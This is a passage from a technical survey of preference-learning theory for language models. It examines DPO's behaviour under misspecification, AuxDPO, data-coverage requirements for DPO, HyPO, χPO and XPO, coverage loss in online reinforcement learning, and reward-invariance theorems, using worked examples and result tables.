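DPO therefore projects the true reward onto the set of rewards the model can express. If the true reward is in the set, every divergence can be zero at once and the counts have no effect. Otherwise, the policy has to fit some pairs badly, and the counts determine which ones. Pukdee and colleagues' result on pooled preferences has the same form, but in their case no reward function could reproduce the preferences, whereas here one exists that the policy cannot express.

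### Three responses and one parameter

Gopalan and colleagues illustrate the problem with a single prompt and three responses whose true rewards are 1, 2 and 0. The policy is proportional to $(e^t, e^{-t}, 1)$, so training can raise the probability of response 1 or response 2 only by lowering the other's. The reference policy has $t=0$ and gives each response a probability of one third, so poor coverage can't explain the problem.

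The implicit rewards are $(\beta t, -\beta t, 0)$ up to a constant. They put responses 1 and 2 on opposite sides of response 3, whereas the true rewards put both above it, so no value of $t$ reproduces all three reward gaps.

Let beta be 2. If nearly all the comparisons are between responses 1 and 3, DPO sets $2t$ to their true gap of 1, so $t = 0.5$. But this also cuts the probability of response 2, the best of the three, from 33% to 19%. The table gives the outcome for other mixtures of comparisons, each with unlimited data that follow the Bradley-Terry model.

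| Policy | $t$ | Probabilities of 1, 2, 3 | Expected reward | RLHF objective |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 0 | 33%, 33%, 33% | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| DPO, only 1 against 3 | 0.50 | 51%, 19%, 31% | 0.88 | 0.72 |
| DPO, only 2 against 3 | −1.00 | 9%, 67%, 24% | 1.42 | 0.89 |
| DPO, equal counts | −0.21 | 27%, 41%, 33% | 1.08 | 1.05 |
| RLHF, local approximation | −0.25 | 25%, 42%, 33% | 1.09 | 1.05 |
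| RLHF, exact | −0.33 | 23%, 45%, 32% | 1.13 | 1.06 |
| Tabular optimum | n/a | 31%, 51%, 19% | 1.32 | 1.16 |

Comparing only 2 with 3 gives the highest reward, but the policy moves so far from the reference that it scores lower than the reference after the KL penalty. With equal counts, DPO does nearly as well as RLHF. Both fall well short of the tabular optimum because the policy class can't represent it, so no training method could avoid that loss.

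DPO can go wrong even when the data are not very lopsided. If the other two pairs are equally common, DPO moves in the wrong direction once comparisons of 1 and 3 make up more than about 65% of the total, whatever beta is. RLHF with the true reward can never reduce the expected reward in this way. The reference policy is always available and has no penalty, so any policy that scores higher on the RLHF objective must have at least as much expected reward.

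Balancing the counts doesn't always help either. Suppose the reference starts at $t=2$, where the three responses have probabilities of 87%, 2% and 12%. With equal counts, DPO lowers $t$ to 1.79 and the expected reward falls from 0.90 to 0.88, whereas RLHF would raise $t$. DPO lowers the reward because response 2 is so rare that most of the probability taken from response 1 goes to response 3.

More data would not help in any of these cases, because the calculations already use exact preference probabilities and the exact minimum of the loss. The estimate converges, as consistency theorems guarantee, but the resulting policy depends on which pairs someone chose to compare. This one-parameter example proves only that such failures are possible, and it does not show how often they happen in a network with billions of parameters.

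### When the reward model is too weak as well

RLHF had an advantage in that example because it used the true reward. With a reward model that could only produce scores of the form $(c, -c, 0)$, it would have made the same mistake as DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* works through the possible combinations. It assumes unlimited data and exact optimisation, and scores each policy by the RLHF objective with the true reward.

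| | Policy can represent the optimum | Policy cannot represent the optimum |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model can represent the true reward | Both methods reach the optimum | RLHF is at least as good, and sometimes better |
| Reward model cannot represent the true reward | DPO is at least as good, and sometimes better | Either method can be better |

The two cells with a one-sided result follow almost directly from the definitions. RLHF with the true reward picks the best policy in the policy class, so no method restricted to that class can beat it. If the class contains the optimum, DPO finds it directly from the preferences, while RLHF may optimise a mistaken reward.

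In the last cell, the two methods tie if the reward model and the policy's implicit reward can express exactly the same functions. If one set is larger than the other, either method can win, as the paper shows with constructed cases. A more expressive reward model therefore does not guarantee that RLHF will do better.

Online DPO, which collects labels on fresh responses from the current policy, changes the weights in the projection. It can beat both methods when they tie in the last cell. But when the policy is the only model that is too weak, in some cases online DPO does no better than ordinary DPO, even with a sampling scheme designed to make its gradient resemble the RLHF objective's.

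Which cell describes practice is an empirical matter, but *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* gives a reason to expect the policy to be the weaker part. A reward model scores a finished response. A policy has to choose tokens one at a time, so at each step it needs the value of everything that might follow. For a token that does not end the response, that value is

$$q^*(y_t) = \beta\log\,\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\Big[\exp\big(q^*(s)/\beta\big)\Big]$$

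where $s$ is the next token and the value of the final token is the reward itself.

Suppose a response earns a reward of 1 if it ends with the correct name and 0 otherwise, and beta is 1. After one opening word the reference policy finishes correctly 90% of the time, and after another only 20%. The two openings have values of 0.93 and 0.30, so the optimal policy must raise the probability of the first relative to the second by a factor of 1.9. To do this, the policy has to encode how the reference would probably have continued, while the reward model only has to check the name. This difference may be why developers can get acceptable results with a reward model much smaller than the policy, such as the 6-billion-parameter one that OpenAI researchers used with a 175-billion-parameter policy in 2022.

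The same paper argues that this extra complexity also requires more data, even when both models can represent their targets. In a constructed task with two-token responses, the reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. With $n$ comparisons, DPO's squared error in estimating reward gaps shrinks no faster than $d/n$, while a reward model that exploits the sparsity achieves roughly $k\log d/n$. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the second rate is about a third of the first, ignoring constants.

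That rate requires an estimator that limits the number of features directly, which is generally impractical to compute. The practical alternative guarantees only about $\sqrt{k\log d/n}$. The lower bound for DPO holds once $n$ reaches about $d^2$, where the practical estimator's guarantee is weaker than $d/n$. So the theorem shows that DPO does worse than an idealised reward learner, but it doesn't show that DPO does worse than the reward models developers train.

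Experiments with GPT-2-large (774 million parameters) matched the table. An existing harmlessness classifier served as the true reward. When the researchers weakened the policy by freezing the first half of its layers, RLHF beat online DPO. When they weakened the reward model by training only its last block and output layer, online DPO beat RLHF, with either a full or a weakened policy.

The first comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the policy class, however, because RLHF received the classifier's scores directly while online DPO learned from preferences. RLHF still had a clear advantage at the largest of three reward scales when neither model was weakened, so something other than a weak policy can produce such a gap.

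### AuxDPO

Gopalan and colleagues propose a repair, AuxDPO, which adds an adjustable offset $\delta(y)$ to each response's implicit reward. With no restriction, the offsets could explain all the preferences by themselves and leave the policy unchanged. AuxDPO therefore allows only offsets that have no effect on the local RLHF solution, which means that they must satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla\log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y)\big] = 0$$

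averaged over prompts. Such offsets form the null space of a matrix built from the reference policy's gradients.

In the three-response example, the condition requires responses 1 and 2 to have the same offset, $c$. With beta at 2, the combined scores are $(2t+c,\,-2t+c,\,0)$, which match the true rewards when $c=1.5$ and $t=-0.25$. The reward differences are then correct for all three pairs, so the number of comparisons of each pair no longer matters. This value of $t$ is also the one that the local approximation gives for RLHF. In a simulation with 50 comparisons of responses 1 and 3 and five of each other pair, the expected reward was 0.90 for DPO, 0.97 for IPO and 1.20 for AuxDPO. These figures match a beta of 1.

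The general theorem guarantees that the minimum of AuxDPO's population loss is the RLHF policy, up to any chosen tolerance, if beta is large enough. In conference slides, Gopalan and colleagues describe this regime as the limit in which beta goes to infinity. In the example, the approximation gets worse as beta falls. With beta at 10, it gives −0.050 for the RLHF solution, while the exact value is −0.053. With beta at 2 the figures are −0.25 and −0.33, and with beta at 0.1 they are −5 and −20. The last error is harmless here because the policy gives response 2 more than 99% of the time with either value, but the theorem doesn't ensure that such errors are harmless in general.

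The training details for the language-model experiments do not give a value for beta. AuxDPO extends a widely used open-source implementation of DPO, and the documentation for Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* lists a default of 0.1. If the experiments kept the default, as seems likely, they ran far outside the regime the guarantee covers.

The null-space constraint is another problem. The theorem requires it to hold exactly over all possible responses. Those responses far outnumber the parameters, so many non-zero offsets satisfy the constraint. In training, however, Gopalan and colleagues have offsets only for the responses in the dataset, and for large models they replace the constraint with a penalty computed on each batch.

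A batch of four pairs has eight responses, far fewer than the 8 billion dimensions of the gradient space, so the responses' gradients are almost certain to be linearly independent. In that case, only all-zero offsets satisfy the constraint exactly, and they turn AuxDPO back into DPO. Gopalan and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that rewards non-zero offsets, so the trained offsets must violate the sampled constraint to some degree.

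The offsets are also small. The implementation caps each one at 1 and multiplies it by beta, so when beta is 0.1, they could change the score gap for a pair by at most 0.2. The method may still work well, but the proof does not apply to it.

### How AuxDPO performed

Gopalan and colleagues tested three models on two benchmarks. RewardBench 2 already includes chosen and rejected responses. For MMLU-Pro, a set of multiple-choice exam questions, the researchers made preference pairs by pairing correct answers with incorrect ones. They trained "in-domain" models on 80% of a benchmark and tested them on the rest. They trained "transfer" models on UltraFeedback, a general preference dataset. The figures are percentage changes from the base model in how often the chosen response scored higher than the rejected one.

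| Model | Benchmark | In-domain, DPO | In-domain, AuxDPO | Transfer, DPO | Transfer, AuxDPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | MMLU-Pro | 57.1 | 63.3 | 8.2 | 14.3 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2 | 56.0 | 66.7 | 14.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | MMLU-Pro | 39.6 | 45.8 | 6.3 | 12.5 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | RewardBench 2 | 77.2 | 86.4 | 14.1 | 43.3 |
| Qwen3 0.6B | MMLU-Pro | 53.1 | 61.8 | 11.3 | 22.2 |
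| Qwen3 0.6B | RewardBench 2 | 55.1 | 65.3 | −8.2 | 18.4 |

AuxDPO beat DPO in all twelve comparisons, most clearly in transfer to RewardBench 2. But IPO beat AuxDPO for Llama 3.2 1B in transfer to MMLU-Pro, where IPO gained 14.6%.

These scores measure how a model ranks two given texts, which is close to what both losses train it to do. In a more demanding test, Llama 3.1 8B answered the MMLU-Pro questions itself. The base model got 25.4% right. After training on UltraFeedback, accuracy was 27.1% with DPO and 39.3% with AuxDPO. After in-domain training, it was 46.6% with DPO and 52.0% with AuxDPO. AuxDPO's 14-point gain over the base model from general preference data is surprising, and would be worth checking even if the theory behind the method had no gaps.

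The tuning favoured AuxDPO, which used DPO's settings and added several of its own. Gopalan and colleagues tried four strengths for the null-space penalty and reported results for the value that scored highest on these same benchmarks. For Llama 3.2 1B on MMLU-Pro, the in-domain gain fell from 45.8% to 39.3% with the weakest penalty, slightly below DPO's 39.6%. That fits the idea that the constraint helps, but it also means that the advantage depends on tuning. AuxDPO also used about 82 GiB of memory on most of the GPUs in the 8-billion-parameter run, compared with 29 GiB for DPO.

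No independent replication of AuxDPO appears to have been published.

### Are very large models close enough?

One could accept all of this mathematics and still doubt that it matters for large models. Gopalan (2025) granted in a talk on the same work, *Your DPO Algorithm is Secretly a Misspecified Reward Estimator*, that DPO is theoretically sound for an infinitely expressive model. A more flexible network's implicit rewards should be able to come closer to the true reward, so the projection should cause less distortion.

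Counting parameters supports this view up to a point. The public version of UltraFeedback used in the AuxDPO experiments has about 340,000 pairs, and Llama 3.1 8B has more than 10,000 parameters for every response in them. Only these pairs matter, because the projection gives no weight to pairs that nobody compared. A network of that size could probably reproduce the right gap on every pair in the dataset, and it would then not have to trade off one pair against another according to how often each was compared. The three-response policy went wrong because it had three pairs to fit and only one parameter.

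Fitting the compared pairs is a much weaker condition than realizability. Almost every response a model could produce is missing from the data, and training changes the probabilities of these responses only through the parameters they share with the responses in the data. A bigger network can fit the pairs without trading one off against another, but that doesn't determine the probabilities of the other responses.

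The experiments do not settle the question. Gopalan and colleagues varied the fraction of parameters they trained, with 20 random seeds for each setting. Accuracy generally rose with the fraction, with diminishing returns beyond 75%, and AuxDPO had a marked advantage when only the last layer or a small adapter was trainable. Both findings would be expected if limited capacity hurts DPO. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also cites experiments by Swamy and colleagues as evidence that policies need a larger scale to avoid misspecification.

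On the other hand, AuxDPO kept its lead when every parameter was trainable, and its lead on in-domain MMLU-Pro was roughly 6 points for both Llama 3.2 1B and Llama 3.1 8B. Either an 8-billion-parameter model is still too restricted, or part of the gain is unrelated to misspecification. Neither paper measured how far the true reward was from the set of rewards a model could express, and 8 billion parameters is small by current standards.

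The projection result suggests a more direct test. An experimenter could generate labels from a known reward and train the same model several times, changing only how often each pair appears. If the model can represent the optimum, and the data and training are sufficient, every run should end at the same policy. If the policies differ more than they would from a change of random seed alone, and this persists as the data grow, the model is probably too limited for the theorem to apply. Repeating the test at several model sizes would show whether the problem fades with scale. Gopalan and colleagues varied the pair counts this way only for the three-response policy.

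## Do the training data cover what the proofs require?

The DPO loss constrains only the relative probabilities of the responses in the dataset, which are a tiny fraction of those a language model could give. A policy can therefore come arbitrarily close to the minimum of the loss while mostly producing text that no annotator has judged. Theorists have worked out how much coverage several methods need and designed losses that need less. The coverage coefficients they use are hard to measure, but published results imply that some are enormous.

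### Global and single-policy coverage

Let $\mu(y|x)$ be the probability that the source of the training data produces response $y$ to prompt $x$. Coverage is global if one constant works for every candidate policy $\pi$:

$$\max_{x,y}\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)} \le C_{\mathrm{glo}}$$

Single-policy coverage requires a limit for only one policy, usually the optimal one. A common version replaces the maximum with an average over that policy's own responses:

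$$C^{\pi} = \mathbb{E}_{x,\;y\sim\pi(\cdot|x)}\left[\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}\right]$$

This coefficient is 1 when the policy matches the data source, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the source rarely produces. In the first example with responses A, B and C, $C^{\pi}$ for the optimal policy is 1.5 if the data also came from the reference policy. The global constant is 5, because the candidates include a policy that always answers C, which the reference policy gives only 20% of the time.

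The constant can be far larger for long text. A policy that always gave one 100-token response with a probability of $10^{-22}$ under the data source would need a constant of $10^{22}$. A finite dataset is also much sparser than its source. UltraFeedback contains at most 680,000 responses, while there are $10^{500}$ possible 100-token texts. Most of those texts are gibberish, but an ordinary question still has far more sensible answers than the handful that annotators compare.

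### What the loss leaves free

Suppose a prompt has three responses, $y_1$, $y_2$ and $y_3$, with rewards of 1, 0 and −4, and the reference policy gives each a probability of one third. Annotators compare only $y_1$ and $y_2$. With beta at 1 and unlimited comparisons, the DPO loss is at its minimum whenever $y_1$ is 2.72 times as likely as $y_2$ under the trained policy.

| Probability of $y_3$ | Probabilities of $y_1$, $y_2$ | DPO loss | RLHF objective |
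|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% (RLHF optimum) | 73%, 27% | 0.58 | 0.22 |
| 33% | 49%, 18% | 0.58 | −0.92 |
| 90% | 7%, 3% | 0.58 | −4.24 |

All three policies minimise the DPO loss, including the one that gives the worst response 90% of the time.

Xiong, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback*, describe the minimisers in general. Let $S$ be the set of responses that the data source can produce. A minimiser can put any share $p<1$ of its probability outside $S$, divided in any way. Inside $S$, its probabilities must be proportional to those of the RLHF optimum:

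$$\pi(y|x) = (1-p)\,\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi^*(S|x)} \quad\text{for } y\in S$$

The policy is therefore guaranteed to equal $\pi^*$ only if the source can produce every response that $\pi^*$ can. Although this is a single-policy condition, it requires a language model's source to be able to produce every possible text, because the RLHF optimum gives a positive probability to everything the reference policy can produce.

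Xiong and colleagues assume unlimited data, while Fisch and colleagues considered finite data in 2024, with one label per pair and no response shared between pairs. In that setting, as with any hard label, the loss keeps falling as the gap in implicit reward grows, even if the chosen response becomes less likely. For example, if both responses start at a probability of 1% and beta is 0.1, the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.0004 when the chosen response drops to one in a million and the rejected one to $10^{-40}$. The policy then places more than 99.999% of its probability on text outside the pair. Even responses that annotators saw and preferred can therefore lose almost all their probability while the loss approaches its global minimum.

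Where training ends depends on the starting policy and its parameterization as well as the loss. In the three-response example, gradient descent in a tabular class never changes the logit of $y_3$, so a policy that starts at the reference finishes with $y_3$ at 31%. In a neural network, updates to shared parameters would also change that logit, which can help or hurt.

Song and colleagues give an example where it helps. They describe each response by two features: (1, 0) for $y_1$, (½, ½) for $y_2$ and (0, 1) for $y_3$. The reward is a weighted sum of the features. Comparisons of $y_1$ and $y_2$ reveal the difference between the two weights, which also determines how $y_3$ compares. If the weights are 1 and 10, DPO correctly raises the probability of $y_3$, which nobody compared, and lowers the other two. (The paper prints the weights as 10 and 1, but $y_3$ would then be the worst response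 and its probability would fall.)

In a simulation with 100 responses and 16 features, Song and colleagues used comparisons among only half of the responses. Both DPO and online reinforcement learning raised the probability of the best response, which was in the other half. Without shared features, DPO raised the average probability of the unseen responses regardless of their quality. Generalisation can thus make up for missing data, but only when the features predict the reward. Coverage is also not enough by itself, since Gopalan and colleagues' one-parameter policy went wrong even though the reference covered all three responses equally.

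### Why online reinforcement learning needs less

Song and colleagues used an example in which the reference policy never produces $y_3$ to prove that DPO and IPO need global coverage. They assume that DPO's implicit reward has a small mean squared error $\varepsilon$ over the reference policy's responses. If beta is 1 and the implicit rewards of $y_1$ and $y_2$ are both 0.1 too low, their total probability is 90.5%, and the remaining 9.5% has to go to $y_3$. This makes the KL divergence from the reference infinite and the RLHF objective minus infinity.

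The KL divergence is infinite only if the reference probability is exactly zero, which language models do not produce. With a reference probability of $10^{-22}$, the same 9.5% would add about 4.6 to the KL divergence, a large but finite penalty.

They also proved upper bounds on how far each method can fall short of the best RLHF objective:

$$J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{DPO}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{glo}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big), \qquad J(\pi^*) - J(\pi_{\mathrm{RLHF}}) = O\big(C_{\mathrm{loc}}\sqrt{\varepsilon}\big)$$

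In the second bound, $\varepsilon$ is the reward model's error. The constant $C_{\mathrm{loc}}$ limits the probability ratio only for policies whose KL divergence from the reference is at most $2R/\beta$, where $R$ is the largest absolute reward the reward model can output. RLHF always stays within that distance because the penalty for going further would outweigh any possible gain in reward. DPO's implicit reward is unbounded, so the same argument doesn't guarantee that DPO stays within it.

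The difference between the methods therefore depends on bounded rewards as well as fresh samples. Song and colleagues acknowledge that RLHF would fail in the same example if its reward model could give $y_3$ an infinite reward. They also show that DPO would have RLHF's guarantee if one first removed every policy beyond the KL limit.

Even the local constant can be very large. With $R$ at 1 and beta at 0.1, RLHF can multiply a response's probability by up to $e^{20}$, or about 500 million. A tighter KL limit may not prevent large ratios either. A policy can have a KL divergence of only 1 from the reference and give 10% of its probability to a response that the reference produces less than twice in a million attempts.

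### HyPO, and what its results imply about coverage

Removing distant policies one by one is impractical, so Song and colleagues propose Hybrid Preference Optimization (HyPO). It adds a KL penalty to the DPO loss and estimates the penalty from responses that the current policy generates during training. These responses need no labels or reward model. The table gives averages over three seeds on the Reddit summarisation task, with GPT-4 as the judge.

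| Model | Method | Win rate | KL divergence from reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | DPO | 42.2% | 44.9 |
| Pythia 1.4B | HyPO | 46.4% | 27.1 |
| Pythia 2.8B | DPO | 44.4% | 69.0 |
| Pythia 2.8B | HyPO | 50.5% | 49.0 |

Llama-3-8B-Instruct's length-corrected win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 26.0% to 28.4% with DPO and to 30.7% with HyPO. But HyPO had a lower win rate than PPO on summarisation, and Song and colleagues suggest that their theory may not explain all of online RLHF's benefits. HyPO's gains may come simply from stronger regularisation, which DPO could get from a larger beta.

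The comparison gives KL divergences rather than coverage constants, but each divergence implies a minimum for the constant. KL divergence is an average log ratio, so the largest ratio must be at least the exponential of the KL divergence. For the smaller DPO model, this means $C_{\mathrm{glo}}$ is at least $e^{44.9}$, or about $3\times10^{19}$. Ignoring constant factors, the reward error $\varepsilon$ would have to be below about $10^{-39}$ for the DPO bound to guarantee a shortfall of less than 1. Even the corresponding HyPO policy has a ratio of at least $6\times10^{11}$. The theorems identify a real weakness in DPO, but the bounds are much too loose to show that any of these trained policies is good.

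### Penalising poor coverage directly

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2025) argue in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* that the KL penalty is too weak because it grows only with the logarithm of the probability ratio. Their method, chi-squared preference optimization (χPO), adds a penalty on $C^{\pi}$, computed with the reference policy as the data source. This coefficient equals the chi-squared divergence up to scaling and a constant. χPO modifies the DPO loss by replacing $\log z$ with $z+\log z$, where $z=\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)$, and clipping the resulting reward gap.

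The new term limits how much the optimum can raise any response's probability. If rewards run from 0 to 1 and beta is 0.1, the KL-penalised optimum can multiply a response's probability by up to about 22,000, while the χPO optimum can multiply it by up to about 11.

Their main theorem compares the trained policy $\hat\pi$ with any other policy $\tilde\pi$. With a suitable beta and probability at least $1-\delta$, the difference in expected reward is at most a constant times

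$$V e^{2R_{\max}}\sqrt{\frac{C^{\tilde\pi}\,\log(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}}$$

Here $n$ is the number of comparisons, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class, rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, and $V$ limits the gap between any two implicit rewards. The theorem assumes that choices follow the Bradley-Terry model, that the reference policy generated both responses in each pair, and that the policy class contains the optimum of the new objective. $V$ also caps every policy's probability ratio at roughly $V/\beta$. Developers can enforce the limit $V$ by measuring and clipping implicit rewards.

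Huang and colleagues illustrate the benefit with four responses. One is common and fairly good, with a reward of 0.5 and a reference probability of one half. Two are rare, with probabilities of $1/(2n)$ each; one has a reward of 1 and the other 0. The fourth is common and has a reward of 0. With $n$ comparisons, there is a good chance that neither rare response appears, in which case the data cannot show which of them is better. The table assumes that $n$ is 100 and that the fitted reward function has the rewards of the two rare responses the wrong way round.

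| Policy | Fairly good response | Bad rare response | True expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 50% | 0.5% | 0.26 |
| DPO, β = 0.1 | 40% | 60% | 0.20 |
| DPO, β = 0.2 | 83% | 10% | 0.42 |
| χPO, β = 0.1 | 93% | 3% | 0.47 |

DPO at the smaller beta does worse than the reference policy. Raising beta fixes most of the problem, but χPO still does better because it limits how much probability the policy puts on a response that appears in no comparison.

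Huang and colleagues also proved that adding a supervised fine-tuning term to DPO, a popular alternative, lacks this guarantee unless the policy class meets a convexity condition that language models do not satisfy. Their own guarantee depends on the Bradley-Terry model, and they showed that no algorithm can succeed for general preferences with single-policy coverage alone.

Their experiments used a 1-billion-parameter Pythia model on the same summarisation task, with three seeds per setting and GPT-4o as the judge.

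| Beta | Passes through the data | χPO win rate | DPO win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 1 | 56.5% | 55.8% |
| 0.05 | 2 | 56.1% | 50.3% |
| 0.05 | 4 | 48.0% | 38.0% |
| 0.005 | 1 | 50.6% | 14.7% |
| 0.005 | 2 | 52.8% | 3.4% |
| 0.005 | 4 | 51.6% | 0.5% |

The methods perform about equally at the standard setting in the first row. χPO does better when training runs too long or beta is too small, as the theory predicts, but its additional penalty also regularises more strongly at the same beta. The results are stronger evidence that χPO protects against bad settings than that it produces a better policy at good ones.

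In χPO's guarantee, the coefficient $C^{\tilde\pi}$ is at least the exponential of the comparison policy's KL divergence from the reference, so a policy with a coefficient of 1,000 has a KL divergence of at most 6.9. The trained policies in the HyPO table had KL divergences of 27 or more, so the guarantee is useful mainly for comparisons with policies much closer to the reference than those.

The size of the policy class is another obstacle. If every setting of a billion 16-bit weights counts as a separate policy, $\log|\Pi|$ is about $10^{10}$, and with 100,000 comparisons the square root exceeds 300 even with perfect coverage. A finer measure of complexity might give a much smaller number.

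### Collecting the missing data

A method that avoids unfamiliar responses cannot discover that one of them is excellent. *Exploratory Preference Optimization* (Xie, Foster and colleagues, 2024) presents a method, XPO, that instead seeks out responses the reference policy rarely gives and gathers new labels during training.

 Their method, XPO, gathers new labels during training and deliberately seeks out responses that the reference policy rarely gives.

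In each round, XPO samples one response from the current policy and another, $\tilde y$, from the reference policy, and an annotator compares them. The next policy minimises the sum of the DPO loss on all comparisons so far and $\alpha\sum\log\pi(\tilde y|x)$. The second term lowers the probability of the reference policy's responses, which shifts probability toward less familiar ones. If those are poor, training on the new labels corrects the mistake.

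Xie and colleagues proved that sampling from the current policy is not always enough. In their example with two responses, the reference policy almost never gives the better one, and online DPO can remain at least 1/8 below the best value of the RLHF objective for $\tfrac12 e^{1/(8\beta)}$ rounds. That is about 134,000 rounds when beta is 0.01 but only six when beta is 0.05, so the result matters mainly when beta is smaller than developers commonly use.

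XPO's own theorem replaces coverage by the reference policy with coverability:

$$C_{\mathrm{cov}} = \min_{\mu}\;\max_{\pi\in\Pi,\;x,\,y}\;\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\mu(y|x)}$$

This is the global constant for the best possible data source, rather than the available one. In the two-response example it is at most 2, however poor the reference policy. XPO needs on the order of $C_{\mathrm{cov}}\log|\Pi|/\varepsilon^2$ rounds to come within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, ignoring logarithmic factors and the range of the rewards. The theorem assumes realizability and that $|\log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})|$ is at most $V/\beta$ for every policy and response.

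For a tabular class, coverability equals the number of possible responses, so the guarantee is useful only if the policies a network can represent overlap heavily. To check this, one would have to find the highest probability that any setting of the weights gives to each response. The experiments measure benchmark scores instead. After three rounds with an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, XPO had a length-corrected win rate of 29.4% on AlpacaEval 2, against 27.3% for iterative DPO without the extra term. On Arena-Hard the scores were 27.2% and 24.9%. Xie and colleagues warn that changing the random seed can move these scores by three or four points, so neither gap is convincing.

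The baseline in that experiment, ordinary iterative DPO, is more informative. Between its first and third rounds, it improved from 23.3% to 27.3% on AlpacaEval 2 and from 19.2% to 24.9% on Arena-Hard. Each round used new prompts and labels as well as responses from the latest policy, so fresh sampling may not explain all of the improvement.

Coverage theory did predict that fresh samples would be valuable. In 2023, Xiong and colleagues argued that a fixed dataset was unlikely to cover enough responses, and they proved guarantees for a method that repeatedly collects labels on the policy's own output. The next year, Tang and colleagues tested several explanations for the advantage of online methods and concluded that sampling from the current policy was essential. Song and colleagues proved their theorem after that result, so it explains the advantage in hindsight.

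### Losing coverage during training

Sampling from the current policy helps only while that policy still produces good responses. Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, show that online reinforcement learning can destroy the coverage it started with. They define response coverage as the average over prompts of

$$\frac{1}{\pi(\text{optimal responses}\mid x)}$$

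which is the expected number of attempts needed to get an optimal response. Lower values are better.

REINFORCE, the basic algorithm behind PPO, takes gradient steps on expected reward. In one example, the starting model gives an optimal response with probability at least 1/6. During training, the expected number of attempts needed to get an optimal response grows exponentially in $1/\sqrt{\varepsilon}$, where $\varepsilon$ is the permitted shortfall in reward, even though the average reward keeps rising. Training then almost stops, because a response that the policy hardly ever produces contributes almost nothing to the gradient.

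Training can make a better response less likely relative to a worse one. In a tabular class, each step changes a response's logit in proportion to its probability times the difference between its reward and the average reward. Suppose the best response has a reward of 1 and a probability of 17%, another has a reward of 0.9 and a probability of 50%, and the rest have a reward of 0. The second response's logit rises about twice as fast as the first's.

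The theorem assumes exact gradients and a tabular class, so neither sampling noise nor limited capacity causes the problem. A KL penalty toward the starting model does not prevent it, since a penalty weak enough to allow a near-optimal policy also allows the collapse. The proposed remedy is to periodically reset the reference policy to the latest policy. Each stage can then make a small improvement under a strong penalty, and together the stages can still move the policy far from the starting model. The paper proves that, if the policy is a softmax of a linear function of fixed features, several algorithms with such resets reach near-optimal policies, and that the resources they need depend on the starting model's coverage.

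These results concern reinforcement learning with a known reward, so they do not directly apply to DPO. But when answers can be checked, response coverage is much easier to estimate than the other coefficients. If a model solves a mathematics problem in 5% of its attempts, that problem contributes 1/0.05, or 20, to the average. Developers could track this average during training, although very rare successes would take many samples to detect.

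## Do the invariance theorems describe trained models?

Invariance theorems identify features of the rewards or the data that developers can safely ignore. Some hold for any network, but others fail as soon as people's preferences or the model depart from the theorems' idealized assumptions.

### Adding a constant to every reward for a prompt

A reward model may score every answer to a hard prompt low and every answer to an easy one high. DPO's second lemma shows that an offset that depends only on the prompt, $f(x)$, does not change the RLHF optimum. Developers want this property because pairwise comparisons cannot reveal the offset.

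The result doesn't depend on the closed form of the optimum, although the original proof uses it. For any policy, the average of $f(x)$ over its responses to $x$ is $f(x)$. The offset therefore adds the same amount to every policy's score, so the best policy remains the best, even among the policies a small network can represent and even if people's choices violate the Bradley-Terry model.

DPO has the same invariance because its loss uses only the gap between two scores. But this also means that, unless comparisons link all the responses to a prompt, each separate group of responses has its own free constant. If annotators compare one pair out of 100 possible responses, there are 99 groups, and 98 constants remain free after normalisation. The probabilities of the two compared responses can then rise or fall together without changing the loss.

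The table shows how three losses change when both probabilities shrink by the same factor. The reference policy gives each response a probability of 1%, beta is 1, and KTO's reference point is fixed at zero. The length-normalised loss is SimPO's loss without the margin, calculated for responses of 10 and 20 tokens.

| Chosen, rejected | DPO loss | KTO value (higher is better) | Length-normalised loss, chosen is shorter | Length-normalised loss, chosen is longer |
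|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4%, 1% | 0.22 | 1.30 | 0.74 | 0.55 |
| 0.4%, 0.1% | 0.22 | 1.19 | 0.80 | 0.51 |
| 0.004%, 0.001% | 0.22 | 1.00 | 0.94 | 0.42 |

DPO's loss is the same in all three rows. KTO is a pointwise loss, which scores each response separately, so its value falls as the chosen response becomes less likely. This also makes KTO sensitive to how strict annotators are with each prompt. If a strict annotator marks both answers bad, KTO lowers the probability of both, while a lenient annotator's labels would raise it. DPO would treat the two annotators identically if they agreed on which answer is better. KTO's sensitivity helps if both answers really are bad, but not if the labels only reflect the annotator's mood.

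Length normalisation also removes DPO's invariance to multiplying both responses' probabilities by a common factor, but it does not reliably prevent those probabilities from collapsing. When the chosen response is longer, reducing both probabilities by the same factor lowers the loss. The loss stays constant only if both probabilities fall by the same factor per token.

### Moving reward from one token to another

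Reinforcement learning is often easier when feedback arrives throughout a response and not only at the end. Potential-based reshaping provides such feedback without changing the goal. It assigns a number $\Phi(s)$, called a potential, to each partial text $s$ and changes the reward for adding token $a_t$ to

$$r'(s_t,a_t) = r(s_t,a_t) + \Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)$$

Over a whole response, the intermediate potentials cancel. If the potential of every finished text is zero, the total reward changes only by $-\Phi(s_0)$, where $s_0$ is the prompt. This is another offset that depends only on the prompt, so it changes neither the preferences nor the optimum for any network. The condition fails when a length limit cuts off a response, because the potential of the unfinished text doesn't cancel.

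In *From r to Q*, Rafailov and colleagues showed that DPO's implicit reward for each token is itself a reshaped reward:

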